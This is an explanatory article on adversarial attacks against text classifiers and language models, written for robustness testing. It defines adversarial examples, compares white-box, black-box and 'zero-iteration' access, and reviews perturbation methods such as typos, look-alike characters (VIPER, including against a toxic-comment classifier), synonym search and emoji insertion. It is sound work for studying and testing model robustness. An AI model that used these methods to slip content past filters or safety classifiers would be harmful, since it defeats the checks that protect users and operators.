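# White-box, black-box and zero-iteration adversarial attacks on text models

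## Text models, adversarial examples and the terms needed

An adversarial attack on a text model is a small change to the input that makes the model answer wrongly even though the meaning of the text stays the same. For example, a spammer might get a message past a filter by misspelling one word. Developers also attack their own models as a test, because accuracy on clean text can overstate how well a model handles the typos and rewordings of real use. *perturber* (2026) makes this point and catalogs text changes for such tests. The model being attacked or tested is called the target model, and a perturbation is a change to its input text that should preserve the meaning.

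The idea of adversarial examples comes from image recognition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) coined the term for pictures that a neural network mislabeled after changes too faint to see. In one series, the network labeled every altered picture an ostrich. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel et al., 2016) describes an early attack on a text model, a classifier of movie reviews. Researchers now run the same kind of test on large language models.

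### From text to probabilities

A sentiment classifier for film reviews is a model that labels each review as positive or negative. The correct label for the ten-word review "The plot is slow but the acting is truly wonderful" is positive.

A neural network computes with numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts the review into tokens, the units in the model's fixed vocabulary. It usually keeps a common word as one token but splits a rare or misspelled word into several, at the extreme into single characters. In an example from the lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, "beeaaaach" is split, while the long but common "undoubtedly" stays whole. The review's ten words are all common, so they would probably make ten tokens. If the last word were misspelled as "wonderfil", it might become "wonder" and "fil".

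The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers that goes by the name of embedding. Papernot and colleagues' classifier had a dictionary of 10,000 words and 128 numbers for each, so the ten-word review would enter it as 1,280 numbers. Layers of arithmetic combine these vectors, using constants (the weights) that training has set, and end in one score per label. A function with the name softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the positive score is a and the negative score is b, then

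p(positive) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Suppose a is 2.2 and b is 0. The probability of "positive" is then 0.90, and the classifier gives the right answer.

The loss measures how wrong that output is. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*). For a single review, it is L = −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the right label. At p = 0.90 the loss is 0.11; at p = 0.30 it is 1.20. With two labels, the model's answer becomes wrong once p drops below 0.5 and the loss passes 0.69, so an attacker who wants an error tries to raise the loss.

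The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. If the slope for one coordinate of "slow" is 0.5, raising that coordinate by 0.01 adds about 0.005 to the loss. For a small change δ to all the embeddings e at once,

L(e + δ) ≈ L(e) + g · δ,

where g is the gradient and the dot means that one multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and moves the weights the opposite way, so that the loss falls. An attack leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input. The approximation holds only close to e, which causes no trouble with images and a good deal with text.

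### What counts as an adversarial example

Write f for the target model, x for the original text and y for the right answer. A changed text x′ is an adversarial example if

f(x) = y, f(x′) ≠ y, and x′ means the same as x.

If the classifier had already labeled the review negative, the attack would have no correct answer to change. If someone replaced "wonderful" with "dreadful" and the label changed to negative, the classifier would be right. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) warns about this second case, because changing one word can change the correct answer along with the model's, which makes the test invalid. But if replacing "truly wonderful" with "truly superb" produced the label "negative", all three conditions would hold. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) found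 a real case in a review that complained of terrible acting and a terrible plot. They changed "terrible" to "horrific" or "horrifying" and swapped two other words for near-synonyms, and the classifier went from 78 percent confidence in "negative" to 60 percent confidence in "positive".

The third condition is harder to define for text than for images. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) sets out the definition that text research adopted from image research, in which the attacker looks for the x′ with the smallest distance ‖x − x′‖ that still changes the label. The distance between two images can be computed by subtracting their pixels, but it is unclear what to measure between two sentences. Substituting "superb" or "dreadful" changes the original review by exactly one word in either case, although the two words have opposite meanings. *Reevaluating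 Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces distance with yes-or-no constraints on meaning, grammar, character overlap and whether a reader would suspect tampering. The attacker's purpose determines which constraints apply, and human judges or automatic scores can check each one.

The test requires that y remain the right answer, and preserving the meaning is only a proxy for that. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but changes its correct label. An edit can also change the meaning without changing the right answer. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017) describes attacks that add a sentence to the end of a passage. The addition changes what the passage says, but the example is valid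 as long as the new sentence does not contradict the right answer. For sentiment, preserving the meaning and preserving the right answer nearly always coincide, which is one reason reviews are convenient test material.

The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of originally correct inputs that the attack turns into errors. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and an attack flips 630 of those, the attack success rate is 630/900, or 70 percent, and the accuracy after the attack is 27 percent. Counting only originally correct inputs avoids crediting the attack with the model's ordinary mistakes, so Alzantot and colleagues tested only reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly. The rate also depends on how much the attacker may change. They allowed changes to at most 20 percent of a review, or two words in a review of ten, and counted anything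 beyond that as a failure. They noted that a looser limit would raise the success rate and lower the quality of the texts.

Many studies instead report accuracy before and after a change. The two measures can disagree because a random typo sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one, which offsets a new error when accuracy is calculated.

### Characters, words, punctuation and sentences

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts attacks by the unit of text they alter: characters, words, sentences, or a mixture. It counts changes to punctuation and spacing as character changes. Treating punctuation separately is useful because adding a comma leaves every word unchanged.

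| Level | The review after the change | Effect on the model's input |
|---|---|---|
| Character | The plot is slow but the acting is truly wonderfil | The last word may break into unusual tokens |
| Word | The plot is slow but the acting is truly superb | Another word's tokens take the place of the original ones |
| Punctuation | The plot is slow, but the acting is truly wonderful! | Extra tokens appear among the same ten words |
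| Sentence | The plot is slow but the acting is truly wonderful. I saw it on a Tuesday. | The same ten words sit in a longer text |

A character change misspells a word and relies on the reader to recognize it anyway. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imitate ordinary typing errors by replacing a letter with its neighbor on the keyboard or swapping two adjacent letters, as in "porblem". People still understand the word, but the tokenizer passes different tokens to the model. Character changes are also the easiest to undo, since a spell-checker catches many of them.

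Word-level changes leave the spelling correct, and their effect depends on which words are chosen. Besides swapping synonyms, an attacker can delete words that carry little content. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) describes such deletions, mainly of fillers such as "also" and "actually", as well as a punctuation-level change that inserts punctuation marks or digits at random. In the example review, deleting "truly" would lose little, but deleting "slow" would remove the reviewer's complaint, even though the review would stay positive.

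At the sentence level, an attacker can add text or paraphrase. Adding text is easy as long as it doesn't affect the correct answer. A paraphrase, such as "The story drags, but the performances are superb", must preserve the full meaning of the original. Most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so paraphrasing reliably is difficult, and *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* gives this as a reason for adding sentences instead.

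These levels are coarse. The catalog in *perturber* has 68 perturbations in 11 families. It exists because each research group wrote its own version of nominally the same change, and small differences between the versions made their robustness figures hard to compare.

### Why text is harder to attack than images

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a recipe for images that takes one step. Compute the gradient of the loss J with respect to the pixels, keep only the sign of each entry, and shift every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in that direction:

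η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

In the best-known example from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", each pixel changes by at most ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looks the same, but the model's label changes. The paper attributes this to small shifts adding up. If the input has n numbers and the weights have an average size of m, the worst-case shift moves a linear score by εmn. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.1, the score moves by 0.7 for an input of a thousand numbers and by 70 for one of a hundred thousand, although no pixel changes by more than 0.007 in either case.

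In the review, the same perturbation adds or subtracts 0.007 at each of the 128 coordinates of "slow". The result is not the embedding of any word, because only 10,000 points in the space belong to words. Rounding to the nearest of these points will usually give back "slow", which removes the perturbation. A step long enough to reach a different word may leave the region where the gradient was a reliable guide. The attacker therefore has to choose an actual word for each of the ten positions, rather than make small changes to 1,280 numbers.

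The attacker therefore has to search among whole words. With a dictionary of 10,000 words, the review has 99,990 versions that differ from it in one word and about 4.5 billion that differ in two. Nearly all of them are nonsense or mean something else. Papernot and colleagues used the gradient to choose among the candidates, taking the dictionary word closest to the direction it indicated. They made their classifier mislabel all 2,000 of its training reviews by changing about 9 words in 71 on average. But the opening of one review changed from "I wouldn't rent this one" to the ungrammatical "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". They left grammar and meaning to future work, and many of these texts would probably not meet the three-part definition above.

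The other obstacle is that readers can see every edit to a text. An invisible change to a photograph cannot alter what the photograph shows, so for images the small distance guarantees that the correct label stays the same. Morris and colleagues write that two different strings of text are never entirely indistinguishable. In one of their examples, changing "film" to "films" in a curt, negative movie review switches the classifier's label from negative to positive. Even for a one-letter edit like this, someone has to argue or check that the meaning is unchanged.

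Alzantot and colleagues observe that replacing every word with a close neighbor in the embedding space produces text that looks odd to a reader. Words with opposite meanings can also be close neighbors, because they often appear in the same contexts ("the acting is wonderful", "the acting is dreadful"). For their own attack, Alzantot and colleagues first adjusted the vectors so that a word's nearest neighbors would be synonyms.

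Text models can still be attacked, but an attacker has to search for a suitable edit or choose one in advance. The possible searches depend on whether the attacker has the model's weights, only its outputs, or neither.

### Large language models as targets

A large language model can classify sentiment without special training. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which the prompt states the task and then gives the text, the model answers in ordinary words, and the tester maps that answer to a label. The definition of an adversarial example is the same in this setup.

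It also applies to reasoning tasks, where y is the solution to a problem. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on school mathematics and requires that a changed problem remain logically equivalent to the original. One of its perturbations places an irrelevant statement containing a number before the question.

Current models are more accurate than the classifiers of 2016 on clean text, but simple edits still lower their accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues put a keyboard typo into one word in ten, the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in its standard setting fell from 90.8 to 81.5 percent across four benchmarks of reading, common sense and mathematics. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and spacing changes lowered the scores of even the largest models in its tests by several points, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus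 4.5 lost about as much as models with openly available weights.

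## Stating what the attacker knows

An attack success rate is hard to interpret unless you know what the attacker could see. Flipping 60 percent of a classifier's labels is much more impressive if the attacker never sees its outputs than if they have its weights. Researchers usually describe the attacker's access as "white-box" or "black-box", but they disagree about what those terms cover, and neither term specifies how many queries the attacker sent or how heavily they edited the text.

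### Four levels of access

Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020) present *OpenAttack*, a software toolkit that runs 15 published attacks on text models. They sort the attacks into four classes by what each needs from the target model: gradient-based, score-based, decision-based and blind. The toolkit connects to a target model through functions that return the gradient with respect to the input, the probability of each answer, and the predicted answer. A blind attack needs none of these to generate its text.

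In the earlier example, the classifier labels the review "The plot is slow but the acting is truly wonderful" positive with probability 0.90. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient once and roughly estimate how changing any word would affect the loss. The HotFlip attack uses these estimates to choose which word or character to replace.

A score-based attacker sends the review as a query and gets back 0.90 for "positive" and 0.10 for "negative". If replacing "wonderful" with "superb" lowers the "positive" score to 0.72, the label is still right, but the attacker knows that the edit helped and can build on it. TextFooler, which replaces words one after another, is a score-based attack. Some commercial services return probabilities, and *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) gives Microsoft Azure's text classifier as an example.

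A label-only attacker, which Zeng and colleagues call decision-based, would see "positive" before and after the same edit, so it could not tell that it had made progress. It learns something only when the label changes. SEA, a rule-based paraphrasing attack, needs only the label. A language model that returns text without probabilities also gives its users label-only access.

An attacker with no access sends a text and never sees the model's output. The toolkit's example is VIPER, which replaces characters with similar-looking ones, so "wonderful" might become "wondérful".

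There are also levels of access between these. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, distinguishes services that return probabilities for every label from services that return only the highest few. The distinction doesn't matter for a classifier with two labels, because a probability of 0.90 for one implies 0.10 for the other. With thousands of labels, returning only the highest few hides most of the output.

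An attacker with the weights can compute the probabilities, and one with only the probabilities can work out the label. Attackers can ignore extra information, so more access cannot make the best possible attack weaker, but this guarantee does not extend to actual attacks. Zeng and colleagues ran their collection of attacks against BERT, a language model they had trained to classify sentences from film reviews. It classified 90.31 percent of the unmodified test sentences correctly. Five of the results are below. The similarity score, which has a maximum of 1, comes from a separate model that compares the meanings of two texts.

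| Attack | Class | Unit it changes | Attack success rate | Average queries per text | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Gradient | Word | 47% | 105.4 | 0.93 |
| TextFooler | Score | Word | 90% | 130.5 | 0.87 |
| SEA | Decision | Sentence | 12% | 2.0 | 0.90 |
| VIPER | Blind | Character | 27% | 3.0 | 0.22 |
| SCPN | Blind | Sentence | 68% | 11.0 | 0.56 |

TextFooler had less information than HotFlip but flipped nearly twice as many labels. SCPN, a paraphrasing attack in the blind class, also beat HotFlip, but its texts differed much more from the originals. These figures compare specific programs that edit text in different ways, so we can't use them to measure how much a gradient helps an attacker. Suya and colleagues found something similar for images. They adapted known methods to the case where the attacker sees only the highest probabilities. The adapted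 attacks beat earlier ones for that case but did worse than existing attacks that see only the label.

### One word, several meanings

Zeng and colleagues count score-based, decision-based and blind attacks all as black-box. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) also calls an attacker who sees probabilities black-box, but adds that this is "sometimes noted as greybox". *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists two such attacks, TextFooler and the synonym attack by Alzantot and colleagues, as grey-box and reserves "black-box" for attackers who know less.

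A black-box attacker knows less about the model than a white-box attacker, but how much less is unclear. Li, Liu and colleagues write in one passage that black-box attacks "require no information about the victim model", and in another that black-box methods "can only query final predictions". An attacker who sends 5,000 queries and reads the labels fits the second description, but those labels are information about the model.

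The same attacker might even count as white-box under the definition in *FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023), a paper on cleaning up misspelled input. It applies the term to anyone who has either the model's architecture and parameters or an "unlimited number of examples labeled by the attacked model". With a limited number, the attack is black-box. This is partly reasonable, because a person with enough labeled examples can train a close copy of the model and use its gradients. But those gradients are still not taken from the attacked model itself, and the definition does not specify how many examples separate the two categories.

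"Gray-box", or "grey-box", is the least settled of the terms, and has been used for attackers with anything from access to the model's weights to no knowledge of the model. In *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) it means partial knowledge, such as the training data, the architecture without its parameters, or the logits (the scores that softmax turns into probabilities). Alsmadi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation*, mentions knowledge of the type of features or of training data, and treats "black-box" and "zero-knowledge" as synonyms even though the attacker may have some queries. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), the attacker has access to the target model while training a second model to write adversarial texts, but not during the attack itself. *A Grey-box Text Attack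 Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) objects that this approach needs the target's weights, and describes a grey-box attack as one "with limited to no knowledge of the model".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines white-box, black-box and gray-box attacks in the current edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). White-box attackers know everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings that govern training). Black-box attackers know little or nothing about the system, though they may be able to query it. Gray-box attackers fall in between. For black-box attacks on a finished model, NIST (2025) separates score-based attacks from decision-based ones, as Zeng and colleagues do.

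This vocabulary classifies a common case inconsistently. Many developers release a language model's weights but keep its training data private. Under NIST's general definitions, someone who attacks such a model is a gray-box attacker, since one of the examples given is an attacker who knows the parameters but not the training data. In the chapter on adversarial examples, the same person is a white-box attacker, because white-box requires only "full knowledge of the model architecture and parameters". The chapter's definition suits text attacks better, because computing a gradient requires the weights but not the training data.

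| What the attacker has | Zeng and colleagues | Li, Liu and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, without the training data | White-box (gradient) | White-box | Gray-box or white-box, depending on the chapter |
| Probabilities | Black-box (score) | Grey-box | Black-box (score-based) |
| Final label | Black-box (decision) | Black-box in one passage | Black-box (decision-based) |
| Nothing | Black-box (blind) | Black-box in another passage | Black-box |

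A tester can avoid the whole dispute by writing "sees the probability of each label" in place of "gray-box".

### Four facts to state separately

Readers need to know more about an attack than what the attacker sees. Suya and colleagues also describe whether the attacker can send queries before its final input, what comes back, and how much relevant data it starts with and of what quality. They do this because they found papers that compared a new attack with older ones that worked under tighter restrictions. In one case, they gave the older attack the help of a substitute model, and the new attack's claimed improvement disappeared. For text, papers should also state the size of the edit.

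The number of queries an attacker can make is separate from what each query returns. One attacker may see probabilities but get only ten queries before the service blocks it, while another sees only labels but has no query limit. Suya and colleagues list price, rate limits and the wish to avoid suspicion as reasons an attacker might make few queries. They also describe a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave, which hides the weights but allows any number of queries. According to NIST, recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Anyone reporting a query count should also say what it includes, because every test sends the final text to the target model once to see whether the attack worked, and this query differs from the ones used to find the text.

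Adapting means using earlier answers to decide what to try next. Suppose each of the review's ten words has five acceptable synonyms. Then there are 50 ways to replace one word and 1,125 ways to replace two. An attacker who must submit all its queries in advance needs 1,125 to cover every pair. One who adapts can try the 50 single replacements, keep the one that lowers the probability of "positive" most, and then try the 45 replacements for the other nine words. That takes 95 queries, although it may miss the best pair. The saving also depends on seeing probabilities, because the label alone would usually be the same for all 50 single replacements.

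"Adaptive" also has other meanings. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) calls a black-box attacker adaptive if it can query the target model at all. NIST uses the word for attacks that take the target's defenses into account. Asking whether any edit depended on an earlier answer from the model is safer than relying on the word.

The size of the edit can affect the success rate more than anything else, as the results for SCPN and HotFlip in the table show. If Zeng and colleagues had published only each attack's class and success rate, a reader might have concluded that an attacker who knows nothing about BERT does better than one who has its gradients. Papers have to state the limit on edits in units that fit the change, such as the share of words replaced, the number of characters altered or the number of sentences added. For a paraphrase, which may replace every word, a similarity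 score is more useful than a count.

### What "zero-iteration" means

"Zero-iteration" is not an established term, and no paper on text attacks seems to define it. A workable definition is a perturbation that someone fixes in advance and applies once, with no search and no feedback from the target model. In symbols, the attacker picks a rule T beforehand and sends

x′ = T(x).

An attack that searches makes a set of candidates C(x) and sends the one that looks worst for the model:

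x′ = the c in C(x) for which L(c) is largest,

where L(c) is the loss on candidate c, or an estimate of it. The loss appears nowhere in the first formula. T can still depend on the text, as in "swap the second and third letters of the longest word", which turns "wonderful" into "wnoderful". It can involve chance too, if the tester draws one random typo and keeps it whatever happens.

"Zero-iteration" describes how much the attacker searches for an edit, on a scale from no search to exhaustive search, while "white-box" and "black-box" describe what the attacker can see of the model. The amount of search doesn't depend on access. A developer with all of a model's weights can apply a letter swap without looking at them, and an outsider with no access to the model can run thousands of iterations on a substitute.

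Several older terms are close in meaning to "zero-iteration". They also describe attacks in which the attacker gets no answers from the target, but most of them allow the attacker to search against something other than the target.

The closest term is "blind," which Zeng and colleagues use for attacks made with no knowledge of the target model. The earlier *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) defines it more loosely, since its blind attacker has labeled data with the same distribution as the target's training data and can use it to train a substitute. Scoring one fixed text takes one query, but in the toolkit's results VIPER averaged 3.0 queries and SCPN 11.0. Presumably the attacks produced several versions of each sentence and the toolkit tested them on BERT. If it counted a success whenever any version worked, the success rates of 27 and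 68 percent overstate how often a single fixed edit would work.

The term "no-box" comes from research on images. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines a no-box attacker as one who has no access to the target's training data or outputs, only some samples that the target probably classifies correctly. Such an attack can still require a lot of computation. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) trained small substitute models on at most 20 images each, for up to 15,000 steps, and then ran another 300 iterations to refine each perturbation. The attack made no queries while it searched for a perturbation, but it was far from zero-iteration. With ten face images per attack, it cut the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition system from 100 to 15.4 percent.

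"Zero-query" has the same limitation. *SemAttack* (2022) uses the term when the target is unavailable during the attack and the attacker sends texts optimized against BERT. In *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), zero-query methods work "without any information from the target model", but one of them queries a substitute model for feedback. Every zero-iteration attack is zero-query in this sense, but a zero-query attack can involve a long search.

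"One-shot" and "single-shot" refer to the number of tries an attacker gets. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes a one-shot attacker as having a single chance to fool the model, with no fine-tuning of the example. The survey mentions this while listing the resources of white-box attackers, so a one-shot attacker may know everything about its target. The term is also ambiguous for language models, where it usually refers to a prompt that contains one worked example.

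An attacker with "no interactive access" may still know a lot about the target. In *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), the attacker cannot query the target but knows the dataset and the family of models it belongs to.

### Cases that test the definition

The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack on images by Goodfellow and colleagues, has one iteration rather than zero, even though it involves no trial and error. NIST describes it as a single iteration of gradient descent. More importantly, the step uses the target's gradient, which is feedback about where this model is weak on this input. A text attack that computes the gradient once and replaces the word it points to is therefore a white-box attack with one iteration.

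An edit chosen on another model also fails the test, because the attacker has still searched for it, even though the search didn't involve the target. The edit works on the target to the extent that the two models share weaknesses. *SEP-Attack* (2026) is a recent text attack of this type, intended for situations where making many queries is impractical.

An attack is harder to classify when the search took place long before the attack was run. UAT, another attack in the *OpenAttack* collection, uses gradients to find a change that works across many texts and then applies it to all of them. It averaged 2.0 queries per text and flipped 43 percent of BERT's labels. Someone who saw only the last step would take it for a fixed change. A milder version of this problem arises when a tester picks a typo rule because it worked against other models in a published study, since the choice then uses some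 feedback from those models. A strict definition of zero-iteration would exclude such a rule, but nearly every sensible perturbation draws on past results, so it is more useful to require the tester to disclose where the rule came from. A rule that someone optimized against a model, as in UAT, should not count as zero-iteration.

Then there is the best of ten random edits. Each typo on its own is zero-iteration, since nobody consulted the model about it. Keeping whichever one causes an error consults the model ten times, which makes this a label-only attack with ten queries. The difference in the result can be large. Suppose a random typo flips the label 10 percent of the time. If that chance is the same for every text and each draw is independent, at least one of ten typos succeeds with probability

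1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

If instead a tenth of the texts flip under any typo and the rest never do, ten tries succeed no more often than one. On real data, the success rate for ten tries should be between 10 and 65 percent. A tester who runs ten typos and reports their average is only measuring the single-try rate of 10 percent more precisely, and the test remains zero-iteration.

An attack with "zero" in its name can still change the model's input. *Emoti-Attack* (Zhang, 2025) presents a "zero-perturbation" attack that puts emojis, or emoticons such as ":)", before and after a text. It reports a perturbation rate of 0 because the words stay the same. But the emojis are part of the model's input, so adding them is a perturbation in the ordinary sense, just as adding a comma is.

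The attack is also thoroughly optimized. A generator writes a sequence of emojis for each text. Zhang first trains it to match the sentiment of the text and then improves it by reinforcement learning, which rewards sequences that succeed as attacks. The quantity to maximize is

log p(strongest wrong label) − log p(original label),

where both probabilities come from the target model. It rises above zero when the model comes to prefer the wrong label. In one experiment on texts labeled by emotion, the generator's top choice alone changed the answer of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 79.5 percent of texts, with an average of 1.00 query. Allowing up to 30 sequences raised this to 96.1 percent with 3.77 queries. These averages evidently leave out the queries that training the generator required. An emoji can also alter which emotion a reader would find in a text, so some of the changed answers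 may not be errors, even though Zhang requires the emojis to match the text's sentiment.

This is a score-based black-box attack because it uses the target's probabilities, and it does most of its searching in advance. A zero-iteration version would add the same smiley to every text and record the results.

### A form for testers

The form below is for recording facts without the disputed words. Its second question is about what the attack uses, because a developer often has access that a given test doesn't use. The entries describe two invented tests of the film-review classifier.

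| Question | Test A: fixed typo | Test B: synonym search |
|---|---|---|
| Which model and version is the target? | Review classifier, version 3 | Review classifier, version 3 |
| What does the attack use from the target: gradients, all probabilities, the highest few, the label, or nothing? | Nothing | All probabilities |
| How many queries may it make per text, apart from scoring the final version? | 0 | 200 |
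| How many queries went into training or tuning the attack beforehand? | 0 | 0 |
| Does any edit depend on an earlier answer? | No | Yes |
| Which other models or data helped to choose the edit? | None | A list of synonyms |
| How does the attack choose the edit? | Swaps the second and third letters of the longest word | Replaces one word at a time and keeps the swap that most lowers the probability of the right label |
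| How large may the edit be? | One swap in one word | 20 percent of the words |
| How many versions of each text count toward the result? | One, whatever the outcome | The first that causes an error, or none |

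## Testing with one fixed change and no feedback

The simplest way to test a text model is to pick one change in advance, apply it to every text and count the errors. This is a zero-iteration test, and it takes two queries per text, one for the original and one for the changed version.

A small effect is easy to confuse with the model's ordinary variation or with the results of the tester's own choices. To guard against both, the tester writes down the change before seeing any output, runs the original and changed texts under identical settings, and compares the answers pair by pair.

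### Choosing the change

"Add a typo" is too vague to be a fixed change, since the tester could still choose the word and the kind of typo later. A complete rule for the film-review classifier might be to choose one word of at least five letters at random, with seed 0, and swap its second and third letters. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed should produce the same choices. In *perturber* the seed is part of each request, and the catalog's 63 deterministic edits gave the same output in 20 repeats with each of five seeds.

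Fixing the seed doesn't always make results repeatable. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an analysis whose thresholds moved by up to 0.02 despite a fixed seed, because the program went through the questions in a different order each time. Saving the changed texts and publishing them with the results is safer than relying on a seed.

The position of the edit matters too. In a positive review, a typo in "wonderful" damages the clearest sign of sentiment, while a typo in "the" probably does nothing. A tester can measure the average effect by placing typos at random. Deciding in advance to misspell the longest word, or every adjective, will usually do more damage than random placement. But if the tester uses the target model's scores to find the most important word, the test becomes a search that relies on feedback.

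If the rule combines several edits, it must specify their order. In *perturber*, capitalizing each word and then deleting the space turns "hello world" into "HelloWorld", but the reverse order gives a different string.

### Ready-made edits: VIPER and Zéroe

*Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) introduced VIPER, the attack that replaces characters with look-alikes. Its one main setting is a probability p. VIPER replaces each character in the text with probability p, without consulting the target model. The ten-word review has 41 letters, so p = 0.1 would change about four of them.

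The replacements come from one of three lists. The easiest to read has a single accented version of each letter, such as "ĉ" for "c". Another includes every character whose Unicode description names the same letter. The hardest to read uses characters whose images are most similar pixel by pixel, which can turn an "h" into a "b". Six people tried to restore the original sentences, and even at p = 0.8 they got at least 93 percent of the characters right on average with every list.

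The language software of the time did much worse. With the Unicode list at p = 0.4, three programs that label each word's part of speech fell below 60 percent of their scores on clean text. A program that converts spelling to pronunciation lost 40 percent of its performance at p = 0.1. A classifier of toxic comments held up best, and its loss did not reach 30 percent until p = 0.9. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the tasks use different measures and the one for toxic comments gives 0.5 to a model that guesses.

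Eger and colleagues also report a success rate of 24.1 percent on toxic comments at p = 0.1. They counted any drop in a comment's total toxicity score as a success, which is looser than the attack success rate defined earlier because a lower score may leave every label unchanged. In 55 percent of the successes, the program happened to alter a word from a list of 20 offensive words. This suggests that it matters where the changes fall, but telling how much would require the same figure for the failures.

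A year later, Eger and Benz (2020) collected ten such edits into a benchmark in *From Hero to Zéroe* and tested RoBERTa on them. The table gives its accuracy on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. RoBERTa scored 90 percent on clean text, and guessing would score about 33 percent. The probability p is the share of words that the edit targets.

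| Edit | "Wonderful" after such an edit | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | wöndeŕful | 53% | 35% | 34% |
| Inner letters shuffled | wrdnoeful | 68% | 53% | 52% |
| All letters shuffled | fdonlwuer | 70% | 46% | 38% |
| Vowels removed | wndrfl | 72% | 52% | 41% |
| Symbols inserted | won:der:ful | 76% | 52% | 35% |
| Keyboard typos | wonderfil | 77% | 60% | 44% |
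| Typos from Wikipedia's edit history | wonderfull | 78% | 66% | 56% |
| Last letter removed | wonderfu | 80% | 73% | 72% |
| Words joined | trulywonderful | 86% | 78% | 69% |
| Respelled by sound | wunderful | 87% | 85% | 83% |

Eger and Benz meant nine of their ten changes to be harmless to a human reader. They included the tenth, a full shuffle, for completeness and did not expect people to read it easily.

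The rows show edits of different sizes. Removing the last letter changes one character in each targeted word. The look-alike edit applies the probability twice, first to the words and then to the letters inside them, so at the lowest level it should alter only about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of letters, yet it lowered performance the most at that level. Eger and Benz suggest that RoBERTa splits words at unfamiliar characters, which lengthens the input and can push the end of a text past the model's limit. The sound-based edit was weak partly because it often returned the original spelling. Across the whole benchmark, performance fell roughly in line with the number of characters changed.

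Fixed edits are also easy to train against. When Eger and Benz retrained RoBERTa on the edit they then tested, its accuracy on the inference task rose by 20 points on average. When they trained it on all the other edits instead, accuracy rose by 10 points. A model may therefore score well on a public benchmark only because its developer trained it on that benchmark.

### Running both versions under the same settings

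"Identical settings" covers the model version, the instructions, the length limit and anything hidden that the provider adds. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that the current date, which is often in a hidden part of the prompt, can affect a model's results. A tester who runs the originals on Monday and the changed texts on Tuesday may therefore have changed both the text and the date. It is better to send the two versions of each text one after the other.

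A classifier like BERT gives practically the same probabilities each time for the same text. A language model that writes its answer usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token, which makes it the natural setting for a paired test.

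Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation in a model's output. Providers process many users' queries together, and the grouping and the hardware can slightly change the computed probabilities. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight tasks with settings that should have fixed the output, and accuracy still varied by up to 15 percent. Some models, such as GPT-5, don't let the user choose a temperature (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025).

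The tester therefore also needs to run the originals twice to measure how often answers change when the text does not. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes such a repeat with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On one set of 18 flawed items, the model correctly rejected 9 in the first run and 8 in the second, but only 11 of the 18 verdicts were the same in both runs. Four of the nine correct verdicts must therefore have become wrong, and three wrong ones correct. If a tester had made an edit with no effect between the two runs, the measured attack success rate would still have been 4/9, or 44 percent.

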